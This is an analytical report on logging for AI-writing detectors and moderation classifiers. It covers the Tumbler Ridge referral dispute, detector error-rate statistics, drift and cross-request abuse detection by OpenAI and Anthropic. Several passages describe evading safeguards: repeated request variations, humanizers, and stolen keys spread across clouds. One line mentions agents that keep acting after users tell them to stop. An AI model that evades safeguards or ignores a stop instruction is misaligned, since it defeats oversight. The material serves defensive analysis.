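On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it did not see "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened another account, which the company's system for catching banned users missed. OpenAI found it only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,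 later apologised for not alerting them in June.

OpenAI's own admissions establish that its automated system flagged a dangerous user. The dispute is about what its staff did next, which a log of inputs and scores does not cover.

The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force. In complaints filed in September 2026, they allege that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the referral decision (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The plaintiffs allege that Lehane or someone under him made the decision on "information and belief", the legal phrase for something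 they suspect and expect to find evidence for.

The chat logs could help a court decide whether the threat was credible, but they would not show who recommended what or who made the final decision. OpenAI would need a separate record of which conversations each reviewer saw, what the reviewer advised, and who made the decision, when and why. Staff would write most of this record, so it could contain very little of a user's private text, and OpenAI could keep it for years with much less risk to users than keeping every chat. If the company has a complete record, it could show whether Kwon or the plaintiffs are right.

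O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would now refer the same June 2025 account to the police under its revised criteria. The new criteria allow for a user who does not mention a target, a means and a time but may still be about to commit violence.

Solomon then asked OpenAI to apply its new standards to old cases. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Altman agreed. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the request covered every message flagged in the past year, and that Solomon said the reassessments were already under way. OpenAI did not comment on the request.

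OpenAI can do this review only if it still has the messages, not just their scores, because someone has to read a conversation to judge whether its writer is about to hurt people. A review limited to flagged messages would also miss dangerous conversations that the classifier passed.

OpenAI had saved the chats, but it and Altman fought in the lawsuits to keep them sealed from outsiders. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled that they had not given specific, compelling reasons for a seal. She ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December but withheld conversations about making weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she objected to a blanket seal partly because the media had already published much of the material. Mother Jones had printed accounts of the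 chats in September and November, and the second quoted unnamed sources. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had more difficulty. The office ordered OpenAI to produce documents for its own investigation, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company challenged the order in the province's Supreme Court.

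The provincial government is also suing, and claims that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No log can confirm that, because the answer depends on what the police would have done after the call.

### Whether a stored score carries too much weight

A classifier that misjudges an essay will normally misjudge it again on a rerun, which is a serious objection to keeping scores at all. A time, a version number and an identical second result would have made Newby's 100% score look more scientific without making it more accurate. Adelphi's integrity officer had already told him that the faculty who reviewed the case thought the professor's evidence met their standards. More records from Turnitin might only have made them more confident.

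A vendor's accuracy figures can have the same effect. According to the Raines, OpenAI's documentation puts its moderation tool's accuracy on self-harm content at up to 99.8%. They allege that the tool scored the photograph of a noose at 0% for self-harm.

Stored verdicts can also do harm later. According to CBS News, Newby's parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion. If he had accepted the finding and attended the plagiarism workshop, the 100% score would have stayed in his file and made any later accusation much riskier for him.

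However, the professor had already written the score into his report, so deleting Turnitin's log would have left the score in place but removed the details that could cast doubt on it, such as sentence scores just above the threshold, or a date and word count showing that Turnitin's December 2023 bug with short texts had affected the check. The accuser needs only the percentage, so the fuller record mostly helps the accused.

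This reply works only if the accused can see the log and the university does not treat a high score as proof. Turnitin could give the accused access, but only the university can decide how to treat scores. A rule that a detector score alone never establishes misconduct would help students more than any change to logging.

The reply also fails where an operator keeps the score longer than the text, as can happen with Anthropic's flagged chats. An operator could avoid this by unlinking the score from the account when it deletes the text. It could then still count how many flags each version of its classifier had raised, but it could not use an old flag against a user who can no longer contest it.

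## Measuring a detector's errors and drift from its log

Rechecking a verdict can show whether a detector treated one person correctly, but to learn how often the detector is wrong, an operator needs many checks and the correct answer, or true label, for each. The true label is whether a person or a program wrote the text or, for a moderation classifier, whether the content broke the rule. A detector log does not contain these labels, so someone has to add them.

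### Where the labels come from

A moderator can usually label a post by reading it, but moderators make mistakes. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to sort passages from platforms' terms of service into the categories of an EU moderation database. One of the researchers then read 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. The model had put 60 of them into a category, and the human reader agreed that 37 of the 60 belonged in one. For the other 23, the researchers could not tell whether the model was wrong, the reader was wrong or the categories were too vague. An operator that relies on one moderator per post has the same difficulty, and could measure how often moderators disagree by asking a second one to relabel some posts.

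Reading an essay does not reveal who wrote it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tests language models as detectors and notes that some apparent false positives may have been written by AI. Nobody could verify who wrote the articles, and some newer AI models have a style that detectors do not yet recognise.

Operators also have to decide what counts as AI writing. *SnapJudge* (2026) presents detectors for mathematical papers. With the threshold set to flag only 0.005% of fully human texts, they flagged between 17% and 42% of peer reviews that people had written and AI had polished. Those flags are false positives at a university that allows polishing but correct at one that forbids it, so the same log yields two different error rates. The dispute over Newby's use of Grammarly may have depended on this question.

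Operators therefore test their detectors on texts whose origin they already know. Texts from before AI writing tools existed are the easiest to find, and any flag on one of them is a false positive. Copyleaks ran version 4 of its detector on a million web texts from each year between 2013 and 2024. It flagged 11 of the eight million texts from 2013 to 2020, a false positive rate of about one in 700,000. It then flagged 34 texts from 2021, 48 from 2022, 579 from 2023 and 15,101 from 2024, but these counts mix correct flags with false ones, and nobody can separate them. The small rise in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, could mean that some websites were already publishing generated text or that human writing on the web had changed.

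Old texts have two weaknesses as a test. Copyleaks uses the false positives it finds among them to improve its detector, and a text that has helped to train a detector is no longer a fair test of it. Also, people writing in 2015 did not use today's writing assistants and had not spent years reading AI prose, so a detector could make no errors on their work while wrongly flagging more and more of today's students.

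Researchers can generate AI texts of known origin themselves. To be sure that current writing is human, they have to watch people write, which the University of Kentucky's CELT describes as the only concrete way to verify whether someone used AI. Supervised exam essays would work, though a timed essay differs from one a student had two weeks to finish.

A cheaper option would be to have a second detector label the log. General-purpose models from the leading labs now match trained detectors, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, and at list prices OpenAI's Sol checked 1,000 documents for $27, against $376 for Pangram 4.1. But if both detectors score formal prose too high, they will give the same wrong verdict, and the operator would mistake the match for proof.

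### What flagged texts alone can show

Suppose an operator checks 1,000,000 texts, 100,000 of them written by AI. Its detector flags 1% of the human texts and misses 20% of the AI texts. Assume for now that somebody knows who wrote each one.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| A person wrote it | 9,000 | 891,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 89,000 | 911,000 | 1,000,000 |

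The detector classifies 971,000 texts correctly, so its accuracy is 97.1%, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 90%. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) describe this problem for platforms, which have to publicly report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. They recommend two other measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80,000 out of 89,000, or 89.9%. Recall is the share of the target content that the system catches, here 80%.

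Now suppose the operator keeps only the flagged texts, as it might because those are the ones people dispute. It labels all 89,000 and finds that people wrote 9,000 of them, so 10.1% of its flags are wrong. The false positive rate is a different measure, the share of all human texts that the detector flags. The operator can't calculate it because it discarded most of the human texts.

Detectors with very different error rates can produce the same log of flagged texts. If AI had written 320,000 of the 911,000 unflagged texts, the log would still contain 80,000 correct flags and 9,000 false ones, but the detector would have missed 80% of the AI texts and had a false positive rate of 1.5%.

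An operator that also counted its checks could estimate the detector's error rates a little better. It would know that there were at most 920,000 human texts, so the false positive rate was at least 0.98%. The detector could still have missed anywhere from zero to 92% of the AI texts.

### Sampling and weighting

The operator can solve this problem by drawing 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged texts at random, labeling those 2,000 and deleting the rest. On average, 101 of the flagged texts in the sample will be human-written, and 22 of the unflagged ones will be AI-written.

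Each sampled text then has to count for the texts it represents. There are 89,000 flagged texts, so each of the 1,000 in the sample stands for 89. Each unflagged text in the sample stands for 911. The operator's estimates are

$$\text{false positive rate} \approx \frac{101 \times 89}{101 \times 89 + 978 \times 911} = 1.0\%$$

$$\text{false negative rate} \approx \frac{22 \times 911}{22 \times 911 + 899 \times 89} = 20.0\%$$

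Without the weights, the same 2,000 labels would give a false positive rate of 9.4%, which is far too high, and a false negative rate of 2.4%, which is far too low.

The estimate of false positives is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. The interval for false negatives is wider, about 13% to 27%, because that estimate depends on only 22 texts, each representing 911. If the sample had happened to include 25 AI texts instead of 22, the estimate would have risen from 20% to 22%.

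A sample with very few unflagged texts is almost useless for finding misses. Ranucci and colleagues included only 15 passages that their model had put in no category. Their reader agreed with the model on all 15, but a true miss rate of 18% among such passages would produce that result one time in twenty. They acknowledge that this agreement is weak evidence.

An operator can estimate the false negative rate more precisely with the same number of labels by using stratified sampling, which here means sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 15,000 of the 20,000 missed texts have scores just below the threshold, in a band of 50,000 texts. If the operator draws 200 of the 1,000 unflagged texts it labels from that band and 800 from the rest, and weights each group separately, the margin of error on the false negative rate falls from about 6.6 percentage points to 4.4.

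*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a program that searches for the few paragraphs about wages in notes from a central bank's conversations with firms. To test whether stratified sampling helps measure such a program's accuracy, the researchers simulated a classification task with a rare target. They took 60 random observations from each of ten groups, weighted the results and repeated this 1,000 times. The spread of their recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for simple random sampling.

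Stratified sampling is close to essential for moderation because rule-breaking posts are rare. Facebook labels a sample of the content that people saw and publishes the share that broke its rules, such as 2 in 1,000 posts for hate speech. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 posts contains about two violations, far too few to estimate how many the classifier misses. Wei and colleagues warn that labelling enough random posts would be extremely expensive, and show in simulations that stratified samples make the estimate affordable. They also suspect that the largest platforms already calculate recall internally by comparing the prevalence of violations with the number of takedowns.

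The sampling scheme requires a score for every text, including those the detector let through, but the full content of only the sampled texts. This is roughly the sampled-inputs level of record, with the sampling rate chosen for statistical reasons. The scheme works for a moderation classifier because moderators can supply the labels, but an operator that sampled 2,000 student essays could not label them.

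### What Turnitin learned from live use

Turnitin released its AI detector in April 2023. Seven weeks later, in its first published findings, the company reported that the detector's results in real use differed from those in its laboratory tests (Turnitin, 2023). It investigated papers that teachers and institutions had singled out, and ran the detector on 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT's release.

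Turnitin found more false positives in documents that its detector scored below 20%, and in the first and last few sentences of a document. It also found that the detector was more accurate on longer texts. In response, it added an asterisk to scores below 20%, changed how the detector combined the sentences at the beginning and end, and raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300.

These were useful corrections that the laboratory tests had not prompted. But teachers complain about flags that look wrong and rarely about AI-written essays the detector missed, so complaints reveal false positives and hardly any false negatives. Turnitin did not mention drawing a random sample of live submissions. Most of what it learned seems to have come from the 800,000 old texts, which it did not need to take from its customers' recent work.

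Turnitin also published two error rates that are easy to confuse. It reported a false positive rate below 1% for documents, meaning that it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 100 human documents. It also reported a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, but defined this as the share of highlighted sentences that a person had written. The same kind of figure was 10.1% in the worked example, where the false positive rate was 1%, so Turnitin's two rates are not directly comparable. Of the wrongly highlighted sentences, 54% were right next to AI writing and 10% were nowhere near any.

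Turnitin now tests its detector on more than 700,000 papers from before ChatGPT ahead of every update, and still reports a false positive rate below 1% for documents that it scores above 20%. It did not fully replace low scores with an asterisk until July 2024. The company accepts more misses to keep its false positive rate low, and says that a document it scores at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing.

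Turnitin has also published totals from its verdicts. By 14 May 2023 it had checked 38.5 million papers and scored 9.6% of them above 20% AI. Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) puts the share at 10.3% of 65 million papers by July, and Turnitin's *Anniversary and number of papers reviewed sheds new light on data* puts it at about 11% of 200 million a year after the launch. Over the same period, the share scoring at least 80% AI fell from 3.5% to 3.3% and then to about 3%.

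The totals are not enough to establish that more students were using AI for part of their work and fewer for all of it. During the same year, Turnitin raised the minimum length, changed how it scored introductions and conclusions, and began to detect text that students had run through an AI paraphraser. Some teachers had also allowed AI for the assignment. Any of these could have moved the totals by a percentage point.

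### What the EU's moderation database can establish

The EU's database of moderation decisions is the largest public collection of verdicts recorded without the content they apply to, and researchers have studied well over a billion of its records.

Even records that omit the posts can reveal inconsistencies in what platforms report. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. X described using machine learning that sometimes acts automatically, but its database records listed no automation in any decision. It also reported acting on every item within a day of its posting. Facebook wrote that it removes most violating content automatically, yet recorded no fully automated decisions.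 TikTok's figures for its use of automation differed by around 50 percentage points between the two sources.

A regulator could question the companies about these contradictions without seeing any posts. It could also catch plain errors. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) found more than 12,000 TikTok records from one day in May 2024 that dated the moderation before the content's publication. These were only about 0.1% of that day's records, but a researcher who filtered the data carelessly could end up with a sample in which they were much more common.

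Explaining changes was much harder. Tessa and colleagues searched 1.58 billion records from the eight months around the European elections of June 2024 for signs that platforms had adjusted their moderation. They found several sudden spikes but could explain hardly any of them. One exception was at LinkedIn, which on 11 September acted on an unusual number of comments from mid-July, citing a specific category for harm to elections and civic debate. Had LinkedIn used a general category, as platforms usually do, the researchers would probably have had to leave that spike unexplained too.

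They also found no general change in moderation around the elections, but cautioned that the platforms may have taken steps that the records do not capture.

Vague entries cause much of the difficulty in measuring errors and drift from a log. *Automated Transparency* (2024) reports that 99.8% of decisions cited the platform's own terms rather than a law. Platforms must also describe the facts behind each decision, but Google Shopping used the same paragraph in 99.5% of its records, and TikTok used a single sentence in 98.5%. Tessa and colleagues found that platforms put 42.7% of decisions into one broad category early on and 41.0% a year later.

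Even a careful platform may file similar removals under different categories. Ranucci and colleagues point out that the catch-all category for breaches of a platform's terms has subcategories for nudity, age restrictions and banned goods, which other categories also cover. A platform that removes a nude image can therefore truthfully file it under more than one category, and a rise in one category may mean only that staff changed how they filed removals.

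None of these studies could estimate an error rate. In terms of the worked example, the database contains the total of 89,000 flags, but not how many were wrong or how many texts the detector missed. Trujillo and colleagues also lacked the total number of posts on each platform, so they could not calculate the share each platform removed. A rise in hate speech removals could come from more hate speech, stricter enforcement or a change in the rules, as Wei and colleagues note about removal counts in general.

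### Detecting drift

Drift is easier to notice than to explain. An operator that keeps only scores can compare their distribution in two periods. One common measure is the population stability index. The operator sorts scores into bands, and writes $e_i$ for the share of texts in band $i$ in the earlier period and $a_i$ for the share in the later one. Then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

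The index is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% of January's scores fell into four bands from lowest to highest, and 70%, 14%, 8% and 8% of June's did. The population stability index is then about 0.055. Lenders use this index to monitor credit scores and often treat anything below 0.1 as stable. But if the detector's threshold lies between the second and third bands, the share of texts it flags has risen from 10% to 16%. The index responds weakly to changes in a small group at the top of the scale, which is the group that matters for a detector. Among human texts alone, doubling the false positive rate from 1% to 2% can produce an index of only about 0.007. An operator should therefore track the share of texts above the threshold as well as the index.

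A change in the scores can have three quite different causes.

A change in a detector's false positive rate may come from a change in the content it checks. In its September 2026 test, Copyleaks wrongly flagged 828 of 115,893 articles, news items, blogs and social media posts (0.71%), but only 6 of 74,212 student essays (0.008%). The rows of its results add up to 993 wrong flags, although the printed total is 923. A customer that checked 90% essays and 10% articles would have an overall false positive rate of about 0.08%. If the mix shifted to half and half, the rate would rise to about 0.36% even though the detector was the same.

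AI-generated text may have changed because new models write differently or because writers run the output through a humanizer. The University of Kentucky's CELT warns that such changes can alter a detector's effectiveness in much less than a semester. The first sign is often a drop in flags, which an operator could easily mistake for a drop in AI use.

The operator may also have changed the detector. Turnitin updated its English model in August and October 2025 and released another version in February 2026, and the company reports a new architecture in October 2026. It updates its models for other languages separately. Copyleaks lets customers choose among three sensitivity levels, whose false positive rates in its test were 0.16%, 0.30% and 0.66%. If the log omits this setting, a customer's switch from one level to another can look like drift.

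Stored inputs let the operator separate the last cause from the other two. Suppose the detector flagged 8% of texts in January and 12% in June, and the operator replaced the detector in between. The operator then reruns a random sample of January's texts on the new version, which flags 9.5% of them. Because the texts are the same, the new version accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the rise, and differences between January's texts and June's account for the other 2.5. Without January's texts, the operator would know only that the rate rose by four points.

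The rerun does not show whether the new version is better. The extra flagged texts might be AI texts that the old version missed or human texts that the new one gets wrong. To find out, the operator again needs many labels.

Suppose it wants to notice if the false positive rate doubles from 1% to 2%. It can accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling. The number of human texts it needs in each period is

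$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.98\,]}{(0.02 - 0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300.$$

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. In a sample of that size, the detector would flag about 23 texts before the change and about 46 after it.

Comparing two versions of a detector takes fewer texts, because the operator can run both on the same texts and count the verdicts that changed. If the new version repeats all of the old version's false flags and adds an equal number of new ones, about 800 human-written texts are enough for the comparison.

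Detecting a change in the rate of a rarer error takes far more texts. *SnapJudge* cites a false positive rate of 0.004% from Pangram's own technical report. Noticing that such a rate had doubled would take nearly 600,000 human-written texts per period. Only archives of old writing are that large, which helps explain why Turnitin tests on 700,000 old papers.

Rerunning old papers is a good way to test a new version of a detector, since only the version has changed. It cannot show whether the detector now performs differently on current students' writing, because no current student wrote those papers. To check that, the operator needs 2,300 new texts written under supervision each period, and another 2,300 for every group of writers it wants to check separately. Few universities could collect that many each term, so a low false positive rate could rise several-fold before anyone could prove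 it.

### Whether test sets make the log unnecessary

Logged inputs lack the labels that a test set has, so a vendor could reasonably argue that it should test its detector well and delete everything customers submit.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) built a test set from 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 extracts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each passage, they had four AI models write a counterpart of similar length and content. They then ran three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on both the human and the AI passages.

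At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, OriginalityAI flagged 0.11%, and GPTZero flagged 0.71%. The open-source detector flagged 95%, which would make it useless for nearly any purpose. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. OriginalityAI missed 2.7% of the passages from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37% of those from Claude Opus 4.

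The researchers knew who had written every passage, so they could produce these figures with less work than anyone could from a detector log. A university choosing a detector in August 2025 would have learned far more from these figures than from its own students' essays.

Zero false flags among 1,992 passages is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. At 0.15%, a university that checks 50,000 human essays a year could make 75 false accusations. Jabarian and Imas also compare the detectors under a 0.01% limit on false positives. One false flag among 1,992 passages is already 0.05%, so a detector can meet this limit on the whole collection only by making no false flags.

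Jabarian and Imas report some results with a separate threshold for each genre, tuned on the same passages used for testing. For Pangram, the best threshold ran from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. A customer without labelled texts could not have found those values, so the results at a fixed threshold are a better guide to ordinary use. The collection contains no student essays. Jabarian and Imas did not expect their results to last and called for regular published audits, which they compare to stress tests for banks.

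Newer work suggests that detectors' error rates do change, as expected. In *SnapJudge*, Pangram 4 caught only 32% of AI-written proofs, although Pangram reports accuracy above 99% in other fields. It labelled at most a quarter of the mathematical passages from two recent models, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, as AI or mixed. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes detectors whose miss rates varied widely across models that came out after the researchers had collected their training data.

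Detectors do generalise to new models to some extent. In *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026), a detector that had seen no text from Claude in training caught every Claude text in the test, but it also flagged 3.07% of the human texts, which would be far too many for a university. The *SnapJudge* detector lost only about seven percentage points on proofs, and four on prose, when researchers withheld an AI model from its training. How well a detector generalises seems to depend on the detector, the kind of writing and the new model, and nobody can know how it will do on a particular model before testing it.

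Detectors' performance against evasion has been harder to predict. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through the humanizer StealthGPT. Pangram still caught most of them, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. Karr and colleagues later used a humanizer on research abstracts, and both detectors missed more than 96%. The texts, the humanizer and possibly the detector versions were different, so the results do not contradict each other. But a university that chose Pangram for its robustness in 2025 might have been relying on a result that no longer applied to its students.

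An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 5% of a university's human essays come from people writing in a second language, and the detector flags 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is just under 1%, and the vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. The 2023 test that Schnell recounts shows that such a gap is plausible, although its seven detectors are now old. Jabarian and Imas report results by genre, length and AI model, but not by the writer's first language. Turnitin says its training data included second-language learners, but its headline figure is a single rate for everyone.

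An operator could test for this without a log, using a set of essays by second-language writers. A log that identified those writers would be sensitive, since the operator would have to record students' first languages. Recruiting volunteers for the test seems better.

For detectors of AI writing, the objection is mostly right. Fresh test sets measure errors better than stored essays do, because they have labels. The log is still useful for deciding what a test set should contain. If it records the length, genre and language of each text, along with the detector's score, version and setting, the operator can measure the error rate for each kind of text on a test set and weight the results by the real mix of submissions. This calculation gave the rates of 0.08% and 0.36% for the two mixes of essays and articles. It requires almost none of the essays, though reading a few hundred would help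 the operator check that the test set resembles what people submit.

The objection is much weaker for moderation classifiers. People invent new slang, insults and coded phrases to avoid them, so a test set that the operator wrote last year will not contain the newest ones. Moderators can label a random sample of live posts, which gives the operator current content with true labels. If the operator keeps only the text of flagged posts, it will miss the phrases that its classifier does not yet recognise.

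## Finding misuse that shows only across many requests

Some misuse involves no single message that breaks a rule. In August 2026 Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks a chatbot about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. As The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains, each question looks like ordinary research when read separately, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

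A moderation classifier that scores one request at a time would give each of these questions a low score, and a human moderator who saw only that question would probably agree. Lowering the classifier's threshold would mostly flag students and system administrators.

### What the requests reveal together

The base-rate formula for flagged essays extends to this problem. Let $\pi$ be the share of accounts that are preparing an attack, and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the requests from one account. If the requests are independent of each other once we know which kind of account sent them, the odds that the account is preparing an attack are

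$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Pr(x_i \mid \text{attack})}{\Pr(x_i \mid \text{no attack})}.$$

Suppose one account in 100,000 is preparing an attack, and each suspicious question is four times as likely to come from such an account as from an innocent one. The chance that an account is preparing an attack is then about 0.004% after one suspicious question and about 91% after ten.

The real gain would be smaller, because the requests are not independent. Security professionals who defend networks ask all ten questions too. If one account in 1,000 belongs to such a professional, there are 100 professionals for every attacker, and an account that asks all ten questions has only about a 1% chance of belonging to an attacker. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs other information, such as the user's job, which an employer has and an AI lab often lacks.

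A thief who has the secret key that a company's software uses to identify itself to an AI lab can send requests that appear to come from the company. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that such requests look ordinary one at a time. A reviewer has to notice a change from the company's normal behaviour, perhaps in the hours, volume or type of work.

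Someone may also send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 500 will succeed. The classifier may flag most of these attempts, so counting flags per account could expose the pattern.

Sometimes nobody intends any harm. AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and OpenAI is also concerned about agents that keep acting after a user has told them to stop. A reviewer can recognise this only by reading the instruction together with what the agent did next.

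### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and responses for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which could keep that arrangement for older models but had to turn on retention wherever they wanted to use the new ones. Consumer accounts and ordinary business customers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their text. For customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the stored text stayed in that cloud.

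Anthropic said it keeps requests because of the models' capabilities. It argued that its classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests, which is impossible if the company discards each one immediately. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The same policy limits staff access to the text and requires every viewing to be logged.

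In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike its data-logging rule and that the rule could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It still called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many companies in regulated industries understood the reason for the rule but still found it difficult to use the models. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Some firms also have to restrict confidential documents, such as legal advice or drug safety reports, to staff with training and clearance that Anthropic's reviewers lack. This is Anthropic's account of the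 complaints, but it is consistent with the comments of customers quoted in the announcement, who mostly praise keeping custody of their logs.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing instead of following Anthropic's rule. The system looks for patterns across related requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. It covers approved business customers, and consumer ChatGPT accounts keep their existing settings.

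As before, OpenAI's classifiers first score each request on its own. If a classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Microsoft. These details come from *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's implementation guide by the consultancy Convective. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of the records. If the customer uses its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open them.

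OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that looks at related exchanges together. When it finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can use the category and severity to act against the account. The customer investigates using its own records and can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text if it appeals. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

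Software cannot review encrypted text of this kind without decrypting it somewhere, so the customer has to trust that only the reviewing program sees the contents. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the team building private infrastructure at OpenAI, discusses stronger assurances than a written promise, such as remote attestation, which lets a machine prove to an outsider which program it is running. The talk's summary lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for such systems.

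Private Safety Processing may also miss the pattern that Houze described. Her questions look harmless one at a time, so a classifier that refers only obvious violations would not refer them, and the reviewer would never see them together. Sampling would seldom help. If the rule selected 1% of exchanges at random, the chance of storing at least two of an attacker's 20 exchanges would be about 1.7%. OpenAI can avoid missing the pattern by having the classifier refer far more than it blocks, including ordinary questions about remote access. How well the system detects this sort of misuse depends heavily on how much the classifier refers, which Convective doesn't report.

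OpenAI started a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper that month, and the paper has evidently appeared, since OpenAI was referring developers to its appendix by late November. The developer documentation lists the system as an option for ZDR customers who set up their own storage, but doesn't give the number who have done so.

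### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff wrote on X that the two companies had reached "the same conclusion - and the same solution". The Stack reports that Anthropic had been working with more than 100 customers on a system that would leave the data in infrastructure the customers owned. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as the company backing away from its retention rule after pushback.

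Under the new system, prompts and responses go into the customer's cloud account, where the customer sets the access rules, holds the encryption keys and can log who opens the data. Once the text is there, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy. Customer-controlled storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

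The automated reviewer reads a rolling window of traffic, looking for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen customer credentials. OpenAI's system selects exchanges before reviewing them. Anthropic does not mention this step, so its reviewer may see much more of the traffic and have a better chance of connecting questions that look harmless on their own. The customer would then also be storing much more text.

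When the reviewer finds possible misuse, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect these cases from its storage or feed them into its existing security alert software, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The team then looks up the stored text and decides whether the misuse is real. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

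The announcement includes no appeal procedure. A customer has little need to appeal a Safety Case that its own staff can dismiss, but Anthropic still scores every request in real time and can act on the results. Even for customers with ZDR, Anthropic keeps its safety classifier results to enforce its usage policy. A customer that lost access because of those results would have the text that could clear it, but would presumably have to persuade Anthropic to review that text.

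Engadget reported on 23 November that Anthropic's business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). The system is in public beta on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, with support for Microsoft's service still to come. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards. An attacker who used stolen keys from several companies on different clouds might therefore leave a few requests in each company's store, with no reviewer seeing them all. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether its reviewer compares traffic across customers.

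### Whether detection requires storage

Both companies argue that they can't detect patterns across requests without storing something, and this much seems right. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, makes the same point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

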